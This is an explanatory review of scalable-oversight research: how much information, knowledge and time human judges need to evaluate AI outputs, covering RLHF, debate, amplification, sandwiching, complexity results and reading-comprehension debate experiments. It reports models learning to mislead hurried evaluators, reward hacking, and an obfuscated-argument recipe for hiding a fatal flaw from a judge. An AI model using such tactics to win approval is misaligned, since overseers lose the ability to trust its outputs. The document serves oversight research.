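# How Much Information and Time Human Evaluators Need to Judge AI Proposals Reliably

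## What are human evaluators asked to do in scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. These methods matter because developers train many AI systems on human judgments. A person, called the judge or evaluator, rates something the system has produced, such as an answer, a program or a plan, and training pushes the system towards whatever was rated highly. Sometimes a second model acts as the judge instead. This works tolerably when the output is easy to check. It becomes unreliable when the output draws on knowledge the judge lacks or would take the judge days to review, because a wrong answer that looks right is then rated as highly as a right one.

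Researchers have proposed helping the judge by providing opposing arguments, answers to smaller questions, notes from an AI assistant, or more to read and more time to think. An informed judgement is the verdict a judge gives after receiving such help. Every scheme needs this verdict to be accurate, but none guarantees that it will be.

### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical score, needs far more trials than people have time to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a solution in which people give feedback on a sample of the system's behaviour, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The reward model scores the system's attempts, and the system adjusts to raise its score while people continue to give feedback. For language models,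 this method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The method relies on the assumption, which Leike and colleagues state openly, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They note an exception for yes-or-no answers, which can be as hard to check as to find. Evaluation is then easier only if the system must also explain its answer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the correctness of an output from the verdict of a person working under a time limit, and both from the reward model's prediction of that verdict. Training raises the prediction, in the hope that correctness will rise with it. Random slips by evaluators do limited harm, because a reward model fitted to thousands of verdicts averages over them. Systematic errors don't average out, because they recur in the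 same direction. If evaluators tend to approve answers that are long, assertive or flattering, the reward model learns to score those qualities more highly and the system learns to produce them.

This is judge hacking, which means winning approval through the judge's errors instead of by being right. A system can do this without intending to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), a call for research on human judges, points out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

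Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's estimate of the agent's play kept rising while the real game score collapsed. New feedback can correct such a fault if people notice it. Wen and colleagues studied outputs whose faults people might miss. They used two small models of the time, with 7 billion parameters each, and gave evaluators three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering runs, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. Three minutes is very little time for a passage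 that long, so the result applies mainly to hurried evaluators. Still, the models had learned to produce errors that such evaluators miss, and some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

### What the judge sees and decides

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of debate. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a bad answer after the opponent has pointed it out. The proposal therefore depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which its inventors treat as an empirical claim.

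In Irving and Askell's example, a person judges a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The Alaska side has nothing to add, so Bali wins. The judge never hears about jet lag or the cost of the flight, but if both debaters are good at picking their strongest line of argument, the line they followed is evidence of how the others would have ended. In the 2018 version of the example, by Irving and colleagues, the debate ends when a debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels they know enough, since they could have felt that after the first exchange or after the passport objection.

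In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding whether to believe it. A system defending Alaska will mention the passport and Alaska's pleasant summers. The judge learns about expedited service, or remembers that it is January, only by asking the right question. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate, to find out what the opponent adds. For this comparison, they usually assign the answers. In the original debate proposal, each debater chose its own answer, and both could choose the same one, whereas Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, told debaters which answer to defend. In an October 2026 comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%,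 and consultancy brought no such gain.

In iterated amplification, the person builds the answer. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a hard question into a series of smaller ones, puts them to copies of the current AI model, and uses the replies to compose a final answer. The model trains to predict that answer directly, and the improved model serves as the assistant in the next round. Someone planning the holiday this way might ask how warm each place is in January, what the flights cost and how long a passport takes. They decide which questions to ask and how to combine the replies, and no opponent will mention the passport if they forget it. The 2018 experiments don't show how well people do this, because a hand-written algorithm played the person's part in five artificial tasks.

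In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, a person judges finished work with help from agents trained in earlier rounds. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for each verdict would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose, and the person uses these reports to score the novel. A person could judge a full holiday itinerary the same way, with one assistant checking visas and another checking prices. Leike and colleagues concede that if the reports neglect some aspect of the work, the next agent may do anything with that aspect. They also leave open whether small mistakes in one round grow into larger ones in the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way of combining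 correlated pieces of evidence. For example, if the assistants all miss the same flaws, five favourable reports are worth little more than one.

AI-assisted rating changes ordinary feedback the least. A person rates a strong model's output with the help of an assistant's comments. In *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the assistant is less expert than the model under review. The rater sees the recommendation of Bali and the assistant's note that the passport may come too late, and has to decide whether the note is true and whether it matters. AISI points out that people can get this wrong by ignoring the assistant out of overconfidence or by following it slavishly.

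### What an evaluator may lack

A person who tries to answer the holiday question alone may lack evidence, such as the date the passport will arrive. They may lack subject knowledge, such as how passport offices work or what Alaska is like in January. Or they may lack the time to compare every destination in every respect.

Missing evidence and lack of understanding need different remedies. A document can supply missing evidence, but it does little for a reader who cannot follow it. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge in a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long who does not know what most of the words mean. Another hour with the proof would not help that judge much either.

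In experiments, the three shortages tend to occur together. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could not finish the text, so the shortage of time became a shortage of evidence. In the other task, people could read the specialised exam questions in full but often lacked the knowledge to answer them. Debate experiments often hide a text or an image from the judge, an arrangement known as information asymmetry. Irving and colleagues recommended it as a substitute for debaters who reason better than the judge, because few such systems existed in 2018. A judge who copes well with a hidden text may do less well against debaters who reason better than they do.

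Some failings fit none of these categories. Evaluators who have read everything and have plenty of time can still believe what they want to believe. Irving and Askell give cognitive and ethical biases as their first reason for distrusting direct answers. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement of their paper, mentions that people's judgements of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally". *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and contested values among the bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside limited attention and limited expertise.

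### The ideal verdict and the threshold

Irving and Askell describe the target by removing all these limits. An AI system should aim for the answer a person would give if they had access to all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as they liked, and had their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid those biases. Philosophers call this condition reflective equilibrium, and it gives meaning to the idea that an answer can be right even though no actual person can supply it.

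Irving and Askell acknowledge that the notion of an ideal verdict is shaky. People may not have a consistent set of values, even apart from their errors. Disagreements between individuals and cultures would remain after any amount of reflection, as would some uncertainty about the future. Researchers also can't observe the ideal verdict, so they use a substitute. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues took as correct the answer that three to five people had agreed on without a time limit.

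Debate is meant to approximate the ideal with a judge who falls well short of it. Irving and Askell expect it to amplify the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. If a judge can check facts but does not know where to look, an honest debater will point to the right place. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once the bias is exposed may end up with an unbiased debate. But a judge who likes to hear a prejudice confirmed will get debaters who confirm it, because training rewards them for doing so. Irving and Askell therefore conjecture that debate works when the judge's ability is above a certain threshold and fails when it is below.

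Irving and Askell call this an intuition and say how it might fail. The region between success and failure could be very large. The threshold could also vary so widely from question to question that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them. This second possibility seems more damaging in practice, because researchers could not certify a judge with a single test. Someone who is good at settling travel disputes might be useless on a disputed proof, so researchers would have to test each kind of question separately. Irving and Askell do not claim to know whether ordinary people meet the threshold. They think it depends on the type of question, the judges' training and what the debaters may say, and that only experiments can find out.

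### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight experiments need correct answers to score the judge, but if researchers already have the answers to the questions they care about, they can train on those and do without a judge. In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed working on tasks where a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. In this approach, called sandwiching, researchers look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgements of the more capable one.

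Bowman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with medical advice. In the inner loop, a group of non-clinicians tries to get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature, and continues until they are convinced that they have succeeded. Clinicians compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have achieved only after this step. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They want a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because with a more capable system there would be no clinicians to catch the mistake.

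Their own experiment was simpler. It used test questions with known answers instead of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. In each of the two groups of five, one participant did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the timed reading), and the researchers excluded both high scorers from the results. The exclusion is justified because the design needs people who lack something the model can provide, but it means that the results describe only people who do poorly on the task unaided. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested deliberately putting able people at a disadvantage by giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who direct software development in everyday language and cannot check the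 code.

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and for some tasks there may soon be none. Cotra expects, by extrapolation, that a technique that has worked across several fields and ability levels, without using anything from the experts, has a good chance of working slightly beyond the experts' level. Another commenter was less hopeful, arguing that a business owner who needs a contract from a lawyer is in much the same position as the non-expert, and that centuries of practice have not produced a good solution.

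An evaluator needs enough information, knowledge and time for their verdict to be fit to train on. We need to know how much is enough and how to tell whether the evaluator had it. The holiday judge's own confidence would have been a poor guide, because Alaska looked like the better choice until someone mentioned expedited service.

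## In theory, how much of an argument must a judge check?

A judge can decide correctly between two competing debaters after reading a tiny part of an argument, provided that the honest debater can find the error in a false argument. Complexity theorists have proved this for questions with exact answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's reading in bits, the zeros and ones that make up a written debate. Its measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does.

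The debate concerns a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, such as whether a timetable contains a clash. After the debaters finish, the judge chooses bits to read from the input or the debate, and can use each one to decide which to read next. The measure counts only the bits the judge reads and ignores the debate's length and the debaters' work, so if the judge reads 30 bits of a billion-bit debate, the count is 30.

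### Checking one step in a million

A computer can answer such a question with a circuit, which is a network of gates. Each gate combines two bits into one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the circuit's final output is 0, and the other, Bob, claims that it is 1. They proceed as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
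2. Bob names one gate. He chooses a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate breaks its rule, or if it is the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true answer is 1, an accurate record ends in 1 and contradicts Alice's claim of 0. To make the record end in 0, she must falsify at least one gate, and Bob can point to it. If the true answer is 0, Alice writes an accurate record and Bob has no false gate to point to. This method is called cross-examination.

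For a circuit with 2^20 gates (just over a million), the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 bits to check it, or 23 in all. For any circuit, the bound is log2(number of gates) + 3, so doubling the number of gates adds one bit. An older method, in which the debaters walk through the circuit from the output back to the input, requires the judge to read about one bit per layer, or about a million bits for a circuit a million layers deep.

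Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. If reaching a verdict would take a long calculation on the transcript, Alice can write out that calculation and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (at most some fixed power of n) and unlimited time, if it also has a crib sheet of similarly modest length that is the same for all inputs of a given size. Debates of reasonable length with an efficient judge can settle the same class of problems even if the judge reads everything, so limiting the judge to very little reading doesn't reduce what such debates can settle.

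The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads k bits can reach at most 2^k different places in the input. If every one of the input's n bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least log2 n bits. Choosing where to read at random saves at most about three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

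For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the lower bound at around 20 readings by the judge, regardless of how complex the problem is. The upper bound depends on the size of the computation, and is about 63 readings for a circuit with n^3 gates, where n is the length of the input in bits.

A person could read even 63 bits in seconds, but a bit is a poor measure of human work. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 only identify where to look, and the other three describe a gate that anyone can check against a table. In a legal contract, however, the disputed step might be a clause whose meaning depends on definitions 40 pages earlier, which the judge must also understand.

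### Counting human judgements

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had already used a measure closer to human work, the number of times the judge has to ask a person for a judgement. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Their example is a model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, but no company can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example.

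The protocol is again cross-examination. Alice writes out the complete reasoning, Bob names one step and the passages it depends on, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater's work is also limited. The honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem would take, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win.

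The judge's time grows with the length of the single question the person must answer. Answering "Does this study have a serious methodological flaw?" counts as one judgement, even if it takes an afternoon.

People also disagree about such questions, so the same paper has a version that allows for disagreement. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study as flawed. It must state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the opponent objects, the question goes to a sample of people, and the model wins the point if close to 75% of them agree.

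This version requires that small errors in the individual judgements have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each judgement's probability is within p of the correct value, the conclusion's probability must be within K times p, for some fixed K. An average over a population meets this condition easily, but a conclusion about whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one mistaken answer reverses it.

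The number of human judgements then grows with K squared but not with the length of the reasoning, though it can still be impractically large. With K = 1, the printed protocol uses about 20 million human responses on the disputed step to test whether the model's stated probability is off by more than one part in 600. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical scheme would surely use a coarser test.

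### Spot checks without an opponent

All these results assume that one of the two debaters argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that it may be unrealistic to assume this, or to assume that both debaters are equally able. They replace the debate with a single AI system that the judge does not trust, and ask how many human judgements it takes to verify its answer.

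If a single wrong human judgement can change a computation's answer, the judge would have to check every judgement the answer rests on. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. If the AI system's final answer is false, more than that fraction of the judgements it reports must be false, and a judge who checks a random sample will probably find one. For ε = 1%, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance of missing every false judgement, whether the computation used ten thousand judgements or ten million. In general, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, although some versions of the protocol need more when later questions depend on earlier answers.

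Sampling works only if the system settles all its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues make it commit to them in advance, for example by sending a checksum, a short code computed from all the answers. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge controls the computer that runs the AI model. The judge saves the model's state, asks one question, restores the state and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset. In a test on computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, the verifier made a median of about 76 calls. The oracle was a small image classifier that guesses handwritten digits from six pixels, so the result isn't evidence about human checking.

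Chen and colleagues think it is natural to ask for robustness in computations based on human judgement, since people make mistakes and an answer that one mistake can overturn is of little use. When a computation isn't robust, they suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority. This doesn't correct systematic errors or help with their own motivating example, again a legal contract. One bad clause in a thousand makes a contract bad, but 300 random checks would miss it about 74% of the time, so the judge needs an opponent who can point to it.

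### When nobody can find the flaw

Cross-examination works only if Bob names the right step. The proof of the 23-bit result assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he always can. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that real debaters often can't. In their debates on physics questions, with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

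Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that it is not prime, so it has prime factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without making progress towards factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is hard. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

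In general, a dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserting both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and a judge who checks 23 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

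A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments, each with around 30 steps and less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater at the end of such an argument, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or would need many flaws to be wrong. The second condition is the robustness that Chen and colleagues later assumed.

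The evidence consists of worked examples from a small group of researchers. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, the recipe requires no special knowledge of physics, and an AI system trained to win debates would have a strong incentive to find it.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, so that Bob can find the error. This loses much of debate's appeal. For a large software change, Alice would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

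### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. He no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that claim down in the same way, and they repeat the process until they reach something a person can judge directly. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other direction.

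Suppose Alice presents ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way again, his next estimate is off by about one point. Since her reward depends on the size of his error, she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that keep a dishonest Alice's reward small, without far more computation than she uses. The computation he needs grows eightfold with each additional claim per round, so Alice has to break her argument into a few claims at a time.

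The drawback is that Bob can defeat an honest, correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts, unless the conclusion can tolerate that doubt. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its parts has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

In the paper's example, the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works. Two thirds of them do, so a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong (ε = 1/4), the errors could, in the worst case, always overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10.

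This number has a large effect on training. When an argument is broken down over ten levels and ρ is 4, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/4^11, or about one four-millionth of the largest reward available in the final round. When ρ is 10, it is one hundred-billionth of that reward. An honest prover may earn more than this minimum, but if it doesn't, training would have to detect a very faint signal.

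The protocol rejects any argument that is not stable enough, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. For the same reason, a judge can't conclude from a rejection that the claim is wrong. Stability was also difficult to define correctly. The definition led to an error in the main theorem in the paper's first version, and three researchers who found and corrected the error were added as authors on the July 2026 revision.

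The honest prover must also know whether each smaller claim in its argument is true. In comments on the protocol, Irving adds that the two debaters need access to the same heuristics, so in practice they should be the same model or similar ones. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot assess.

The results are mathematical, and no experiment has yet established whether people and AI systems can debate this way in practice. The person judges only the last small claim, but it is still unknown whether real disputes break down into stable arguments and whether people judge the final claims correctly. Irving hopes for more experiments with human participants. He thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments at all. If he is right, it is not reassuring that they haven't found any.

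### When the judge makes mistakes

Even when the flaw is found, the judge may misread it and reach the wrong verdict. In cross-examination, the verdict depends on one check, so a judge who gets that check wrong 10% of the time can get the verdict wrong 10% of the time. The theories of doubly-efficient debate and single-system verification largely leave this problem out because they define what is correct by human judgements.

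Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September, make the human the one who carries out the checks, and allow for mistakes. A person reviews a claim from a language model in a series of rounds. In each round they ask for a detail and check it, and a single failed check means rejection. The analysis uses two numbers for each round:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
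- c is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.

In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so a false claim gets through one round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by this bound after each passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk then stays at or below δ, however the model adapts its answers. If the model always answers adequately and there is time for enough rounds, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least cⁿ, where n is the number of rounds. More checks therefore protect better against false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail through human error.

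The running example is a conference organiser who checks whether a schedule has any conflicts by picking requirements at random from a complete list. In one case there are 20 requirements, the organiser carries out 95% of checks correctly, and the acceptable risk of approving a bad schedule is 5%. If a bad schedule might break only one requirement, the organiser needs 62 random checks, and a good schedule is guaranteed only a 4% chance of being accepted. Checking every requirement once would give the same protection against bad schedules with 20 checks. If any bad schedule breaks at least half the requirements, 5 random checks are enough, and a good schedule is accepted at least 77% of the time. Checking a small sample therefore saves human effort only when a false claim has to be wrong in many places.

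Smaller checks can also be worthwhile because people carry them out more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying a matrix multiplication that take the same total effort. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error, but they assume that a person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong result. The alternative is five short randomised tests, each catching a wrong result at least half the time. If the person carries out each test correctly about 99% of the time, the five tests lower the risk to 3.3% and accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. This advantage depends on the assumed difficulty of the tasks. If the full multiplication takes half the mental load, its risk falls to 3.4% and it accepts a correct result more often than the five tests do.

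The study's simulations used a second language model in place of a human, so they don't provide a value for c. Measuring c would be difficult because the guarantee requires it to hold for every kind of check and every answer the AI system might give, including answers designed to confuse. If an organiser always misreads entries in another time zone, c is zero for checks of those entries, and passing one adds no evidence.

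## What must the judge be able to see?

In the theory of debate, the judge can look up any part of the input and trust what is there. Reliable access to the text also matters a lot for human judges. People who could not read a text did far better when debaters quoted it and software confirmed the quotations. Reading arguments did not help people who could already open the text and had the relevant excerpts marked for them.

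Most of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers mainly use its science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and favour questions that readers tend to answer correctly with unlimited time but not in a hurry. The judge chooses between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fiction, judges can almost never answer from general knowledge.

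### Judges who could open the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to read each story and argue for one of two answers to a question about it. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who could see the whole story but had only 90 seconds with it. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with the story and excerpts, and some with the story, excerpts and arguments. They could click on an excerpt to go to its place in the story.

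With the story alone, judges were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding excerpts raised this to between 72% and 74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 68% and 72%. Judges who said they read the excerpts did better than those who said they didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

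The writers had worked independently, so neither could point out an error in the other's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals, each with its own excerpts. The researchers also kept only the better half of their 32 trial judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only excerpts and 72.2% of the time when they also saw arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure made them abstain more often, but the arguments still had no effect.

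### Judges who could not

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues let only the debaters read the story. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so the judge knew it was verbatim. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly reduced their score. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average, and judges were right 84% of the time. In consultancy, where the single adviser had twice as much space per round, sessions took 4.0 rounds on average and judges were right 74% of the time.

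Nobody in this experiment judged without help, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so unaided judges would have done little better than guessing. The comparison with consultancy is less reliable because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the consultancies began about four months after the debates, with a partly different set of debaters.

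When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and often repeated itself. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

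Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did improve judges' accuracy with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a rating model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds. The 21 human judges, who had passed a training phase, were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% unaided. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds didn't make the judges more accurate. In an earlier test, people who could read the stories had scored 89% on hard QuALITY questions, so debate brought judges close to that level with only a few excerpts. Khan and colleagues expect readers would score somewhat higher than 89% on the questions used in their study.

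| Experiment | Judges | What judges could see of the story | Rounds | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowdworkers | All of it for 90 seconds, plus excerpts | 1 | 72–74% (excerpts only) | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | All of it for up to 5 minutes, plus excerpts | 2 | 74.8% (excerpts only) | 72.2% |
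| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Students and researchers | Confirmed quotations | 2.7 on average | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Students and researchers | Confirmed quotations | 3.8 on average | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 21 trained annotators | Confirmed quotations | 3 | 60% (unaided), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
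| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Language models | Confirmed quotations | 3 | 48% (unaided), 54% (consultancy) | 76% |

### What a verified quotation adds

A verified quotation lets a judge check a fragment of a text they cannot read. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debater marks some words as a quotation, and a program labels it verified if those exact words appear in the story and unverified if they don't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. They point out that without this tool, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

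The program checks the wording of a quotation but not what it proves. One question in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine tells a passenger that its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. That line doesn't show who the masters are. A rebuttal then quoted another line from the machine: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A word search would pass both quotations, but only the second is evidence against the bounty hunter answer.

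Whether the comparison group saw excerpts explains much of why some of these studies found a gain and others did not. Parrish and colleagues gave that group the excerpts too, so their null results show only that arguments add nothing to excerpts. In the hidden-text experiments, unaided judges saw neither excerpts nor arguments. Where researchers have separated the two, excerpts account for most of the gain. In the one-turn study, they raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points before judges saw any arguments.

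Khan and colleagues also ran debates with arguments only, with quotations only and with both, hiding the story from the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy was lowest with arguments only and highest with quotations only, because free text made it easier to defend the wrong answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, take this as a sign that the quotation check contributes more to accuracy on QuALITY than the argument does. They add that human supervisors of much more capable systems may not have such a check.

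Quotations alone can't explain why debate beat consultancy, however, because consultants could quote too. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more per round than the debaters and revealed more of the story overall (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were less accurate. An opponent helps the judge by quoting passages that the other side would have left out.

Quotations also don't fully explain the difference between the null and positive results with human judges. The test that removed the arguments from hidden-text debates used an AI judge, and the human studies differ in other ways. The crowdworkers in the one-turn study were in a hurry and read two arguments with no rebuttals, while the judges in the hidden-text experiments had more practice and followed a back-and-forth exchange. To separate these causes, researchers would have to hide the story and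 give the same people quotations alone, arguments alone, and both.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, using AI judges of varying strength. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, argued both sides in debates of three rounds. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read a source text. On those tasks, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than with neither the debate nor the text, but judges did better still when they could read the text themselves.

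In five other tasks, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and any disadvantage was one of ability. Here the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than when it answered alone (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did better alone.

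Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. In the ninth task, which combined text with images, debate made no significant difference.

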